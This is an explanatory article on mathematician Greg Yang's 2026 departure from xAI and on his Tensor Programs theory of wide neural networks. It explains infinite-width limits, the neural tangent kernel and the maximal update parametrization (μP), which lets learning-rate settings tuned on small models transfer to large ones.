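# Greg Yang's departure from xAI in January 2026 and his work on deep learning theory

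## Greg Yang, xAI and the problem of tuning large models

Greg Yang is a mathematician and a co-founder of xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company. On 20 January 2026 he announced that he had Lyme disease and was stepping down to recover, staying on only as an informal adviser (Bloomberg Law, *xAI Co-Founder Yang Leaves Musk's Startup After Lyme Diagnosis*, 2026). Yang had led the theoretical work behind a method that lets developers choose the settings for training a very large model by experimenting on a small one.

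In the abstract of a Toronto talk, *The unreasonable effectiveness of (nonlinear) random matrix theory in artificial intelligence*, Yang (2023) wrote that the method had "become a critical component of frontier artificial intelligence systems", and he named xAI's model, Grok, as one of them. He was describing his own invention, and he gave no detail of how xAI used it. The method was already public by then. Microsoft, his former employer, had explained it in a March 2022 blog post, *µTransfer*, and had released free software for applying it. xAI could therefore keep using the published method without him, and any technical expertise it lost in January 2026 was what Yang could do beyond that method.

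Yang received his bachelor's degree in mathematics from Harvard in 2018. He also won a prize for his undergraduate thesis and an honorable mention for the Morgan Prize, which rewards mathematical research by undergraduates. According to *Greg Yang*, a 2023 episode of the podcast Cartesian Cafe, he took two breaks from Harvard, one to become a DJ and the other to teach himself mathematics, and had wanted since 2012 to bring about artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's). The host titled the part about how Yang got a job at Microsoft Research "Two Fields Medalists are all you need", referring to the best-known prize in mathematics. Yang spent nearly six years at Microsoft and joined xAI in June 2023, according to the LinkedIn profile that Business Insider cited in *xAI cofounder is taking a step back*. He is best known for Tensor Programs, a series of papers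 he began at Microsoft on how very wide neural networks behave.

Musk had incorporated xAI in Nevada in March 2023 and announced it on 12 July. In *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*, Metz and McBride (2023) counted twelve men on its website, including Musk, most of whom had worked at Google or its laboratory DeepMind. Besides Yang, the co-founders were Guodong Zhang and Jimmy Ba, both from the University of Toronto, and Igor Babuschkin, Toby Pohlen, Manuel Kroiss, Christian Szegedy, Tony Wu, Zihang Dai, Ross Nordeen and Kyle Kosic. Ba was probably the best known of them, as co-author of the 2014 paper on Adam, a training procedure. In its launch announcement, xAI (2023) listed Adam and Yang's μTransfer among the methods its team had contributed to the field.

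xAI released the first Grok, a language model built into a chatbot, in November 2023, and had reached Grok 4 by July 2025. In March 2025 Musk combined the company with the owner of the social network X. SpaceX, his rocket company, bought it on 2 February 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI in July. In October, after President Trump had told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "AI", SpaceX changed the name again to SpaceXSI. The company was still called xAI when Yang stepped down. Three weeks later, Fortune (2026) reported that half of the founding team, including Yang, had left.

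### What a network computes and how it learns

A neural network is a long formula with a great many adjustable numbers in it. The formula consists of layers, and each layer turns one list of numbers into another. Inside a layer sit a number of units. Each unit multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called a bias, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. For unit $i$, with incoming numbers $x_j$, weights $W_{ij}$ and bias $b_i$, the output is

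$$h_i = \phi\Big(\sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j + b_i\Big).$$

A common choice for $\phi$ replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without some function like this, a stack of layers could compute nothing more than a single weighted sum.

The width of a layer, written $n$, is the number of units in it. The weights between two neighbouring layers of width $n$ form an $n \times n$ grid, so their number grows with the square of the width, from 65,536 at width 256 to about 67 million at width 8,192. Language models such as Grok use a more complex design, the transformer, but most of their weights also belong to large grids like this. A language model takes in text split into short pieces, called tokens, and outputs a probability for each possible next token.

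Before training, a network's weights are set to random values, called the initialization, whose scale has to suit the width. Suppose the incoming numbers are each about 1 in size, and the weights are independent random draws with mean zero and variance 1. Adding up $n$ products of inputs and weights gives a total of typical size $\sqrt{n}$, which is about 90 at width 8,192, and the next layer multiplies the excess again. If the variance of each weight is $1/n$ instead, the total stays near 1 at every width. Common software does roughly this by default. *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Yang's best-known practical paper, written with Edward Hu and others, opens its explanation with the same arithmetic. It uses the central limit theorem, which says that sums of many independent random terms follow a bell curve, to show that $1/\sqrt{n}$ is the only scaling under which the sum neither vanishes nor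 blows up. This argument applies only at initialization, because once training begins the weights depend on the data and no longer behave like independent draws.

Training changes the weights so as to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training data. At each step the computer works out the gradient, meaning how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and moves every weight a little way downhill:

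$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\,\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)}).$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of all weights and biases, $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ is the gradient, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which scales each step.

An example with one weight shows why the learning rate $\eta$ matters so much. Suppose the loss is $5w^2$, which is lowest at $w=0$. Its slope at $w$ is $10w$, so each step replaces $w$ with $(1-10\eta)w$. At a learning rate of 0.001, the weight shrinks by 1 percent per step and takes about 460 steps to reach a hundredth of its starting value. At 0.1, it reaches the minimum in a single step. At 0.21, every step overshoots the minimum and lands 10 percent farther away on the other side, so after a hundred steps the weight is almost 14,000 times as far from the minimum as at the start. The best rate in this example is half the rate at which training stops converging. In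 a real network, the loss curves more steeply in some directions than in others, and the curvature changes during training, so nobody can calculate the best rate this way.

The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that the developer chooses before training rather than one the network learns from data. Other hyperparameters include the scale of the initialization and the schedule by which the learning rate falls during training. Adam, the procedure Ba co-invented, adjusts the step for each weight according to that weight's recent gradients, but the developer still has to choose an overall learning rate. Tuning means looking for a good combination of hyperparameters.

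For language models, the choice matters most in pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, when the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Later stages start from the pretrained weights and turn the model into a usable assistant.

### The cost of finding good settings

A learning rate that is too high can make a pretraining run unstable or ruin it. If the rate is too low, the loss still falls smoothly, but the developer ends up with a worse model than the same computing power could have produced. Without a second run to compare against, there may be no way to notice.

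The usual remedy is to train the network many times with different settings and keep the best, which is sensible when a run takes an hour. For a large language model, these trials can cost far more than the final run. In an example with invented round figures, one pretraining run costs \$50 million, and a team wants to compare eight learning rates at each of five initialization scales. The 40 runs would cost \$2 billion. If the team could run the same trials on a small model that costs a thousandth as much to train, they would cost \$2 million, or 4 percent of the price of the final run.

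Tuning a small model in place of a large one only helps if the same settings suit both, and with the usual way of setting up a network they do not. Yang, Hu and colleagues trained simple networks with two hidden layers to classify the small photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, and varied the width from 256 to 8,192. They gave every network 20 passes through the data, more than enough for training to settle. The best learning rate moved by roughly a factor of ten over that range, and the rate that worked best for the narrowest network gave very bad results on the widest or made its training diverge. The best learning rate also shifted with width in transformers trained on a small collection of Wikipedia text. These experiments were modest by commercial standards, but a commercial model is many times wider than the small model its developers would tune in its place, so there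 is good reason to expect the same problem there.

Developers had always guessed at settings for large models from their experience with small ones, and *Tensor Programs V* calls the results "hit-or-miss at best". Researchers disagreed about whether the best settings should change with model size. Many who wanted record results tuned each model separately. Others held every setting fixed when they compared a new design with an old one, which is fair only if the same settings happen to be best for both. A good design can lose such a comparison because the learning rate was chosen for the other one. It can also do well in a small model and disappoint in a large one only because the settings did not carry over.

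The most money was at stake in the largest models, but according to the Microsoft post, the larger a model was, the less well tuned it was likely to be. Yang and his colleagues at Microsoft worked with researchers at OpenAI to test a way around this on GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had published in 2020. They tuned a version with 40 million parameters (weights and biases) and copied the best settings to one with 6.7 billion. The tuning took 7 percent of the computing power used to pretrain the larger model. The maximal update parametrization, or μP, made the copying possible. It rescales each layer's initialization and learning rate as the network widens, so that the best settings stay the same.

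### Theory against trial and error

Yang derived μP from theory rather than by training thousands of networks and fitting a curve to the results. Deep learning theory of this kind tries to predict how training will go. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) call for a theory that characterizes the course of training, the representations that form inside the network, the final weights and the network's performance. They point out that researchers have unusually good material to start from, because a developer knows the architecture, data, loss and learning rule exactly, including the initialization and learning rate, and can record every weight at every step. The difficulty is working out how these parts interact across an enormous number of weights that all change at once.

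Theorists therefore try to predict a network's overall behavior rather than each weight, much as physicists predict the pressure and temperature of a gas without tracking each molecule. Physicists often let the number of particles go to infinity, because averages then become exact and the mathematics gets simpler. Theorists can do the same with the width of a neural network. In the random sum above, no individual weight is predictable, but the distribution of the total gets closer to a definite bell curve as the layer gets wider. Yang's papers extend this kind of calculation from a network's initial state to the whole of its training, and from simple layers to practically any architecture.

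Earlier theorists in the field studied which functions a network can represent and how badly a trained model could do on new data in the worst case. Their results were rigorous but suited simpler methods than deep learning. Neural networks train and generalize better than those guarantees can explain. Newer work is less rigorous but closer to what happens in a typical training run, and researchers judge it by experiment.

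The learning rate shows how this differs from engineering by trial and error. Someone who finds the best rate for networks of five widths can perhaps fit a curve and extend it to a sixth. The curve may well be right, but the experiments have to be repeated whenever the architecture or training procedure changes. A researcher who derives the dependence on width from the update equation knows which assumptions it needs, and can work out the rule for a new architecture before anyone has trained one, then check it by experiment.

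Deep learning has so far relied mostly on trial and error. Even Simon and colleagues, who are enthusiastic about theory, write that it plays little part in daily practice and that people found the field's methods largely by experiment. They do say that theory has begun to help in some areas, including the transfer of hyperparameters from small models to large ones. The Microsoft post used the space program as its comparison, where centuries of research on propulsion and celestial mechanics came before the first launch. Simon and colleagues prefer steam engines and aeroplanes, which inventors got working before scientists explained them, and these seem to fit language models better. A company can build a strong language model without a theorist on the staff, though it will probably pay more for its experiments and will have less guidance when a design changes.

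Yang wanted much more from theory than a way to tune models with less compute. When xAI launched, he posted that the mathematics of deep learning was "profound, beautiful, and unreasonably effective" (Digital Trends, 2023). He also said the company would "develop the 'theory of everything' for large neural networks" (Taylor, 2023, *Elon Musk's AI startup is about to release its tech*). On his homepage, Yang wrote that such a theory should provide the optimal way to scale up a network, which hyperparameter transfer partly does, and an understanding of large models robust enough to guide work on their safety.

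## 2019 to 2021: a theory of very wide neural networks

Yang built his theory in stages between 2019 and 2021, beginning with untrained networks and only then taking up training.

### Why a wide random layer is predictable

For example, a layer might receive $n$ numbers, half equal to 1 and half equal to 2, and have random weights with mean zero and variance $1/n$, as before. The products that each unit adds up are independent, so their variances add. Half the products have variance $1/n$ and half have variance $4/n$, so the total has variance 2.5 at any width. By the central limit theorem, the total follows a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, with mean zero and variance 2.5. Every unit has its own weights, so the layer's $n$ totals behave like $n$ independent draws from this curve.

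Suppose each unit then replaces a negative total with zero. About half the units output zero, and the average of the squared outputs should be half of 2.5, or 1.25. An actual layer will typically differ from that by about 0.28 at width 100 and by about 0.028 at width 10,000, because the error in an average of $n$ independent draws shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. The next layer's totals follow a Gaussian whose variance is this average, 1.25, so the calculation needs only one number per layer. With this nonlinearity the number halves at every layer, so developers who use it often start with weights of variance $2/n$ instead.

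With two inputs, each unit produces two totals, which are correlated because the unit uses the same weights for both. Their covariance is the average product of the two incoming lists of numbers. Repeating this kind of calculation layer by layer gives a function of the two inputs, called a kernel, which is the covariance of the network's two outputs. The kernel measures how similarly the untrained network treats the two inputs. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, and its mean and kernel describe it completely.

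Radford Neal discovered in 1994 that wide random networks with one hidden layer behave like Gaussian processes. By 2019 other researchers had proved the same for deeper networks and for simple convolutional networks, a design common in image recognition. But each architecture needed its own paper, and Yang (2019) argued in *Tensor Programs I* that theory would never catch up with practice at that rate. Recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, were particularly difficult because they use the same weight matrix at every step. After the first step, the incoming numbers already depend on that matrix, so the products in the sum are no longer independent and the argument above fails.

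### Tensor Programs and the Master Theorem

Yang solved this by proving one theorem about computations instead of a separate one for each architecture. He first presented it in *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing* (2019), an unpublished manuscript that he later admitted was densely written. The first three Tensor Programs papers then presented it in an easier and more general form. He wrote all four works alone.

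A Tensor Program is a list of computing steps. It starts from some $n \times n$ matrices, whose entries are independent Gaussian draws with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2/n$, and some vectors (lists of $n$ numbers) whose entries are also random. The fourth paper in the series, Yang and Hu's *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020), allows three kinds of step:

- Multiply a vector $x$ by one of the initial matrices $W$, or by its transpose $W^\top$, which is the same matrix with rows and columns swapped.
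- Apply a fixed function to one or more vectors entry by entry, so that the fifth entry of the result depends only on the fifth entries of those vectors.
- Average such a result over all $n$ entries, which gives a single number that later steps can use.

An ordinary layer is a multiplication followed by an entry-by-entry nonlinearity. The averages are needed for some modern components, such as attention, which a transformer uses to relate one token to others. A whole training run fits the format too, because a trained weight matrix is the initial random matrix plus terms built from vectors the program has already computed.

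For every vector $h$ in the program, the theory defines a random variable $Z^h$, which represents the distribution of the entries of $h$ when $n$ is very large. When the program applies a function to a vector, the theory applies the same function to its random variable, and an average over entries becomes an expected value. Multiplying a vector $x$ by $W$ gives a Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[(Z^x)^2]$, provided the program has not also used $W^\top$. In the example above, $Z^x$ is 1 or 2 with equal probability, so its expected square is the 2.5 found earlier.

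The Master Theorem connects these symbolic rules with what happens in an actual wide network:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\alpha=1}^{n}\psi\big(h^1_\alpha,\dots,h^k_\alpha\big)\;\longrightarrow\;\mathbb{E}\,\psi\big(Z^{h^1},\dots,Z^{h^k}\big)\qquad\text{as } n\to\infty.$$

Here $h^1,\dots,h^k$ are any vectors in the program, $h_\alpha$ is the entry at position $\alpha$, and $\psi$ can be almost any function that grows no faster than a polynomial. Anyone with the network could measure the left side, and the right side is a calculation with a handful of random variables. If $h$ holds the example layer's outputs and $\psi$ squares its argument, the limit is 1.25. If $\psi$ multiplies the entries that two different inputs produce, the limit is the covariance needed for the kernel. A researcher can study a new architecture by writing it as a program and applying the rules, without a new proof.

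### What goes wrong with a transpose

The condition about $W^\top$ matters because training needs gradients. Backpropagation computes them by working from the output back to the first layer, multiplying by the transpose of each weight matrix on the way. The same random numbers therefore appear twice in the calculation. Earlier theorists had treated the transpose as an independent random matrix, and their answers still usually agreed with simulations.

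Yang's *Tensor Programs III* (2020) gives a small example of what they were ignoring. It multiplies a random vector $v$ by a matrix $A$ with entries of variance $1/n$, then multiplies the result by $A^\top$. If $A^\top$ were independent of $A$, the outcome would be Gaussian noise unrelated to $v$. But each entry of $A^\top A v$ contains the corresponding entry $v_\alpha$ multiplied by a sum of $n$ squared matrix entries. Each square averages $1/n$, so the sum is close to 1, and $A^\top A v$ is roughly $v$ plus independent noise.

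This happens in more complicated forms throughout training, and the nonlinearities make it hard to track. Yang proved that the correction always has the same form. The product $Wx$ behaves like the Gaussian one would get by ignoring the transpose, plus a weighted sum of those earlier vectors $y$ for which the program used $W^\top y$ on the way to $x$:

$$Z^{Wx}=\hat Z^{Wx}+\sigma^2\sum_{y} Z^{y}\;\mathbb{E}\,\frac{\partial Z^x}{\partial \hat Z^{W^\top y}}.$$

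The hats mark the Gaussian parts, and the derivative measures how strongly $x$ depends on $W^\top y$.

The proof goes through the vectors of a program one at a time. The vectors already computed give a few linear equations that $W$ must satisfy. Given these equations, a Gaussian matrix splits into a part that they fix and a part that is still random. A short program gives only a few equations for a matrix with $n$ dimensions, so nearly all the randomness remains, and the fixed part supplies the correction. *Tensor Programs III* was the first paper of the rewritten series to cover every program. *Tensor Programs I* had left out transposes, and *Tensor Programs II* allowed them only under a condition.

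In *Tensor Programs II* (2020), Yang showed that theorists may treat a weight matrix and its transpose as independent if the output layer has its own random weights with mean zero, used nowhere else in the network. Any interaction between the matrix and its transpose then involves those output weights, so its effect cancels on average. This condition explains why the old shortcut of assuming independence worked so often. Yang also gave a counterexample, a network with two hidden layers and a squaring nonlinearity. The network's output is the average of its last layer. The shortcut gives a mean of 0 for the gradient at the first hidden layer, but the true mean is 2.

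### Kernels for every architecture

This machinery let Yang prove for practically all architectures what others had proved for a few. *Tensor Programs I* established that wide random networks of any standard design, including recurrent networks and transformers, are Gaussian processes. To test the result at a realistic size, Yang fed two sentences, of seven and nine words, to random recurrent networks with 1,000 units that output a number after every word. The theory predicts that the 16 numbers are jointly Gaussian with particular covariances. Across 100 such networks, the measured covariances typically differed from the prediction by a tenth of their size or less. In further tests on four architectures, at widths $n$ from 32 to 8,192, the gap between simulation and theory shrank like $1/\sqrt{n}$.

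A Gaussian process describes a network at initialization, or at most one in which only the last layer learns. For training the whole network, theorists had the neural tangent kernel, which Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018. The idea is to ask how a training step on one example changes the output on another. If the weights $\theta$ move only slightly, the change depends on how similar the gradients of the two outputs are:

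$$f_{t+1}(x)=f_t(x)-\eta\,K(x,x_t)\,\mathcal{L}'\big(f_t(x_t),y_t\big),\qquad K(x,x')=\big\langle\nabla_\theta f(x),\nabla_\theta f(x')\big\rangle.$$

Here $f_t$ is the network's output function after $t$ steps, $x_t$ and $y_t$ are the current training example and its correct answer, $\mathcal{L}'$ is the slope of the loss and $\eta$ is the learning rate. In an ordinary network, $K$ is random at the start and changes as the weights change. Jacot and colleagues showed that in very wide, fully connected networks, $K$ approaches a fixed function at initialization and stays fixed during training. The network then learns like a linear model, which theorists can solve with a formula, yet it can still fit its training data perfectly. This answered an old question about why gradient descent succeeds on a loss with such a complicated shape.

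Yang proved that, in any standard architecture, the kernel at initialization converges to a fixed limit as the network gets wider, and he showed how to compute that limit. He released code to do this for recurrent networks, transformers and a network with batch normalization. *Tensor Programs II* did not cover training, but *Tensor Programs IIb* (2021) extended the result to training dynamics.

*Tensor Programs III* concerns random matrices more generally. As a benchmark, Yang used the Master Theorem to find a new proof of the semicircle law, a classical result about the eigenvalues of large random symmetric matrices. He then studied how strongly the layers of a very deep network stretch or shrink a signal. If the stretching factors spread out as layers accumulate, the gradient is badly distorted by the time it reaches the early layers. Other researchers had calculated these factors and used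 the results to train networks up to 10,000 layers deep, but their calculation assumed a kind of independence between the weights and the activity in the network that nobody had proved. Yang proved it for networks of any architecture with random Gaussian weights, but not for trained networks.

### The choice between a kernel and learned features

The neural tangent kernel has a serious drawback as a model of deep learning, because training in the kernel limit leaves a network's features unchanged. Features are the numbers in the last hidden layer, which form the network's internal description of an input. Developers often reuse a pretrained network by replacing its output layer and training the new one on the same features. Pretraining doesn't help with this if it hasn't changed the features. Yang and Hu showed that in the kernel limit it doesn't help even if the developer then trains the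 whole network. They called this a "fatal weakness" of the theory. Language models depend on pretraining, so the theory cannot describe them well.

A calculation for one training step shows the cause of the problem. Suppose a network of width 10,000 uses the standard parametrization, and the step changes only the matrix between its two hidden layers. The features entering that matrix are each about 1 in size, so their squares add up to about 10,000. The output weights are each about 1/100. If the loss has a slope of about 1, a step with learning rate $\lambda$ shifts each feature in the last hidden layer by about $\lambda \times 10{,}000 \times 1/100$, or $100\lambda$, and shifts the output by about $10{,}000\lambda$. The output stays stable only if $\lambda$ is at most about 1/10,000, and each feature then moves by only about 1/100. The output still changes by about 1 because the 10,000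 small shifts all line up with the output weights. In a wider network the features move even less, and in the limit of infinite width they do not move at all.

By this reasoning, the highest usable learning rate falls in proportion to $1/n$, so a rate that suits a narrow network can make a wide one diverge. Yang and Hu confirmed the trend in networks trained on CIFAR-10.

Width therefore affects training partly through choices that developers rarely thought of as choices. To study them all together, Yang and Hu defined the abc-parametrization. For each layer $l$ there are two exponents, $a_l$ and $b_l$, and the whole network shares a third, $c$:

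- The layer uses the weights $W^l=n^{-a_l}w^l$, where training adjusts $w^l$.
- The entries of $w^l$ start as Gaussian draws with mean zero and variance $n^{-2b_l}$.
- The learning rate is $\eta\,n^{-c}$, where $\eta$ does not depend on width.

In the standard parametrization, every $a_l$ is 0, $b_l$ is 0 for the first layer and 1/2 for the rest, and $c$ is 0. In the parametrization used for the neural tangent kernel, $a_l$ is 0 for the first layer and 1/2 for the rest, and every $b_l$ and $c$ are 0. Both start with the same random network, but they train differently because the multiplier $n^{-a_l}$ scales both the gradient and the resulting change in $w^l$. An exponent of 1/2 therefore makes the actual weights change $1/n$ as much.

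Some choices of exponents give a useless parametrization, which Yang and Hu call unstable if the network's internal numbers or outputs grow without bound as it widens, and trivial if the function it computes never changes in the limit. They proved that in every other parametrization, either the features change by an amount that does not vanish as width grows, or the network's output follows the kernel equation above with a fixed $K$, but never both. The standard parametrization is unstable as usually written. Reducing its learning rate by a factor of $n$ makes it stable but puts it in the kernel regime.

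The result needed a proof because the kernel regime describes how the output evolves, and it is not obvious that every network whose features do not change must obey that particular equation, or that no other simple law is possible. The proof assumes one of two smooth nonlinearities, tanh or a close approximation to the function that sets negative totals to zero. Some assumption is necessary, since a purely linear network that trains only its first layer can learn features while obeying the kernel equation. Yang and Hu expected the dichotomy to hold for nonlinear networks in general. Their theorem covers only plain gradient descent, but *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extended it to adaptive methods such as Adam, with a nonlinear counterpart of the kernel regime in which pretraining still has no benefit.

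Features can change in the infinite-width limit if the output weights are smaller and the learning rate does not fall as width grows. The maximal update parametrization, μP, goes further and lets every layer change as much as possible without making training unstable.

### Tests on words and handwriting

Yang and Hu tested the μP limit on two tasks that depend on learned features. In Word2Vec, an early method of language pretraining, a network learns a vector for each word by connecting words with their neighbours in a text. The vectors then have to solve analogies, such as finding the word that is to "queen" as "man" is to "woman". The researchers trained on two extracts from a 2006 copy of Wikipedia, and their results were as follows:

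| Training text | Width 256 | Width 1,024 | Infinite width, feature learning | Infinite width, kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text8 (71,291 distinct words) | 41.58% | 42.56% | 43.31% | 0.0% |
| fil9 (142,276 distinct words) | 54.24% | 55.69% | 56.45% | 0.0% |

The kernel limit's zeros were inevitable, because its features stay at their random initial values and it in effect picks an answer at random from the whole vocabulary. The finite networks already scored within about two points of the feature-learning limit at width 256, and they came closer as they widened. So for this task, the feature-learning limit is clearly the better description of networks that people can train.

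The other task used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. After training on many similar problems, a network received one example of each of five characters and had to recognize new examples of them. Random guessing would score 20 percent. The kernel limit of a linear network reached 41.68 percent, while a finite μP network with only eight hidden units reached 64.54 percent. Wider μP networks scored higher, approaching the accuracy of the infinite-width μP limit. That limit also clearly beat kernels from nonlinear networks, so in this test learning features mattered more than having a nonlinearity.

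These were very small models, with one hidden layer and, in their μP versions, no nonlinearity. Yang and Hu kept them this simple because the computation needed to evaluate the exact limit that the rules give for a nonlinear network grows exponentially, or worse, with the number of training steps. They could check nonlinear and deeper networks against the theory for only a few steps. The experiments show that features are essential on these tasks, but they don't show how well an infinite-width limit describes a large transformer late in training.

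### Finite width, fixed depth and short training

Nobody trains an infinitely wide network, so Yang compared the limit with simulations in his early papers. At initialization, the two agree very well at around 1,000 units. It is harder to judge how well the limit describes training. Networks in the standard parametrization do learn features at finite width, and Yang and Hu stressed that their negative result concerns only the limit. In the example above, each feature moves by 1/100 in a step at width 10,000, which is small but not zero. The theorem describes the trend as a network widens and is much less informative about any single network.

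The number of training steps is another weak point. The theorems fix the number of steps and then let the width grow, whereas a real network has a fixed width and trains for a long time, so small discrepancies can build up. Aitor Lewkowycz and colleagues had analysed a simple model in which a large learning rate pushes the network out of the kernel regime after a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of the width. Yang and Hu replied, correctly, that this does not contradict their theorem, which covers a number of steps independent of width. They argued that the fixed number is also the more practical case, citing evidence that training a larger model for a shorter time is better for a given computing budget. They added that a version of the Master Theorem with explicit error bounds would let the number of steps grow with width. The evidence about computing budgets is a reason to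 be interested in wide networks and short runs, but it does not establish how wide a network must be before the limit describes a run of a given length.

The early papers also hold the number of layers fixed as the width grows. Developers usually make larger models deeper as well as wider, and the dichotomy does not specify how the learning rate should change when they add layers. Yang studied depth later, between 2023 and 2025.

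A developer can use the theory to choose hyperparameters if it correctly predicts how the size of an update changes with width, even if the infinite-width limit does not match every output of a real network. A calculation like the one for a single training step can give this prediction without simulating an infinite network.

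## 2020 to 2022: tuning a small model to train a large one

In their 2020 paper, Yang and Hu derived the maximal update parametrization for plain gradient descent, but most developers of language models used Adam. *Tensor Programs V* worked out the rules for Adam and tested them on models people wanted to train. Yang and Hu were joint lead authors. Of the other eight authors, three worked at Microsoft and five at OpenAI: Igor Babuschkin, Szymon Sidor, David Farhi, Nick Ryder and Jakub Pachocki. Yang and Babuschkin were later among the co-founders of xAI. The group published a conference version in 2021 and a fuller one in March 2022.

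### How far one step moves a wide layer

Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of the gradient's square, then divides the first by the square root of the second. This cancels the size of the gradient, so each weight moves by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ at each step, whatever the width of the network.

The width does matter to the unit that adds up all these weights. Suppose a hidden unit receives $n$ numbers $x_1,\dots,x_n$, each about 1 in size, some positive and some negative. The gradient for weight $j$ is $x_j$ times a number $g$, which measures how the loss responds to the unit's total. On the first step Adam in effect keeps only the signs:

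$$\Delta w_j=-\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\,\mathrm{sign}(x_j).$$

If the network then sees the same input again, the unit's total has changed by

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Delta w_j\,x_j=-\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\sum_{j=1}^{n}|x_j|\approx-\eta\,n\,\mathrm{sign}(g).$$

Every term shifts the total the same way, because each weight moved according to the sign of its input. At a learning rate of 0.001, the total shifts by about 0.26 at width 256 and by about 4.1 at width 4,096. The total started at about 1, so a step that is reasonable in the narrow network is too large for the wide one.

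With a different input $x'$, the terms no longer all have the same sign, but the numbers entering a layer are usually correlated across inputs. If $\mathrm{sign}(x_j)\,x'_j$ averages 0.3, the shift is 0.3 times as large and still proportional to $n$. If the average were zero, the terms would mostly cancel and the shift would grow only as $\sqrt{n}$. *Tensor Programs V* treats a zero average as rare in training. The rule for the learning rate depends on this assumption, which other researchers have since questioned.

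The initial weights are random and have no such connection to the input, so their contributions mostly cancel, and each weight can be about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size, or 1/64 at width 4,096. A training update needs to change each weight by only 1/4,096 to affect the total as much.

As a network's width $n$ grows, its initial hidden weights should shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$ and the Adam learning rate for them should fall as $1/n$. Common software already scaled the initial weights this way. A learning rate tuned on a small transformer fails on a large one mainly because it isn't reduced as the width grows.

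### The rules for each kind of weight

The other layers need different rules because they add up different numbers of terms. Microsoft's *Maximal Update Parametrization (μP) and Hyperparameter Transfer (μTransfer)*, the web page for the free software, lists three requirements from which the rules follow. The numbers inside the network should stay roughly the same size at every width, the output should not grow with width, and every weight should change as much as possible without making training diverge.

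In a language model, the input weights are a table of embeddings, with a row of $n$ numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Looking up a token selects one row without summing over $n$ terms. An Adam step changes each number in the row by about $\eta$ at any width, so the learning rate for these weights should stay constant. The same goes for biases.

The output weights combine the $n$ features in the last hidden layer into a score for each possible next token. Their updates line up with the features, so these updates should shrink as $1/n$, like those of the hidden weights. The initial output weights also have to be smaller than usual, about $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so that the features can change noticeably without making the output explode. The output then starts at about $1/\sqrt{n}$, but this is harmless because it reaches a normal size after a few steps.

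A developer can keep the output weights at a fixed size and multiply the output by $1/n$ instead of shrinking the weights. Under Adam, dividing a network's multiplier by ten and multiplying its initial weights and learning rate by ten leaves training unchanged. The abc-parametrization describes this freedom. The table below gives μP for Adam in the multiplier form, which is easier to program, and notes where the standard parametrization differs.

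| | Input weights and biases | Hidden weights | Output weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of initial weights | constant | $1/n$ | constant (standard: $1/n$) |
| Multiplier | 1 | 1 | $1/n$ (standard: 1) |
| Adam learning rate | constant | $1/n$ (standard: constant) | constant |

In a transformer, word and position embeddings follow the input column. So do the adjustable weights in normalization layers, which keep activations at a steady scale. The large matrices in the attention and feed-forward layers follow the hidden column, where $n$ is the number of inputs to each matrix.

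Plain gradient descent needs different rules, because its steps depend on the size of the gradient. Under μP the gradients of hidden weights shrink as $1/n$, so their learning rate can stay constant. The rate for input weights has to grow in proportion to $n$. *Tensor Programs V* also considers Adafactor, which scales each update to match the size of the weights. Its updates shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is too slow but closer to the correct rule than Adam's. This may explain why Google could train its T5 language models with one set of hyperparameters from 220 million to 11 billion parameters, while OpenAI had to lower the learning rate for larger versions of GPT-3.

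Transformers also need a change to how they scale attention scores. The model computes how much attention one token should pay to another by multiplying two lists of $d$ numbers, a query and a key, entry by entry and adding up the products. The original design divides this sum by $\sqrt{d}$, which is right for random queries and keys. During training they become correlated, and the sum can grow in proportion to $d$. At $d=64$, perfectly aligned entries of size 1 give a sum of 64, compared with about 8 for unrelated ones. μP therefore divides by $d$. Microsoft's example code multiplies by $8/d$, which equals $1/\sqrt{d}$ at the common size of 64, so existing models of that size are unchanged.

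### Why one learning rate is not enough

A network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity is enough to show what goes wrong in the standard parametrization. It takes a single number $x$ and outputs $f(x)=(V\cdot U)\,x$, where $U$ and $V$ are lists of $n$ weights. The entries of $U$ start at about 1 and those of $V$ at about $1/\sqrt{n}$. A step of plain gradient descent at learning rate 1 adds $\theta U$ to $V$ and $\theta V$ to $U$, where $\theta$ is a number that depends on the data and does not grow with width. The output becomes

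$$f(x)=\big(V\cdot U+\theta\,U\cdot U+\theta\,V\cdot V+\theta^2\,U\cdot V\big)\,x.$$

The change in the output weights contributes the term $U\cdot U$, which is about $n$, so the output explodes as the network widens. The change in the input weights contributes $V\cdot V$, which is only about 1. Dividing the learning rate by $n$ keeps the output bounded, but the input weights then hardly learn. In μP, the entries of $V$ start at about $1/n$, and the learning rate is $1/n$ for $V$ and $n$ for $U$. Both terms then contribute about $\theta$ at every width.

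*Tensor Programs V* found the same imbalance in transformers trained with Adam. In the standard parametrization, the output scores and attention scores grew with width after one training step, while the word embeddings changed by the same amount at every width. If a developer makes a network 16 times as wide and divides its only learning rate by 16, this protects the hidden layers, but the embeddings then learn 16 times more slowly.

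The best single learning rate is therefore a compromise. In experiments on Wikipedia text, the standard transformer of width 8,192 did worse than the μP version of the same width, even after the researchers tuned the standard model's learning rate. Scaling only some of the hyperparameters correctly does not solve this, because the others then need more and more adjustment to compensate as the network widens.

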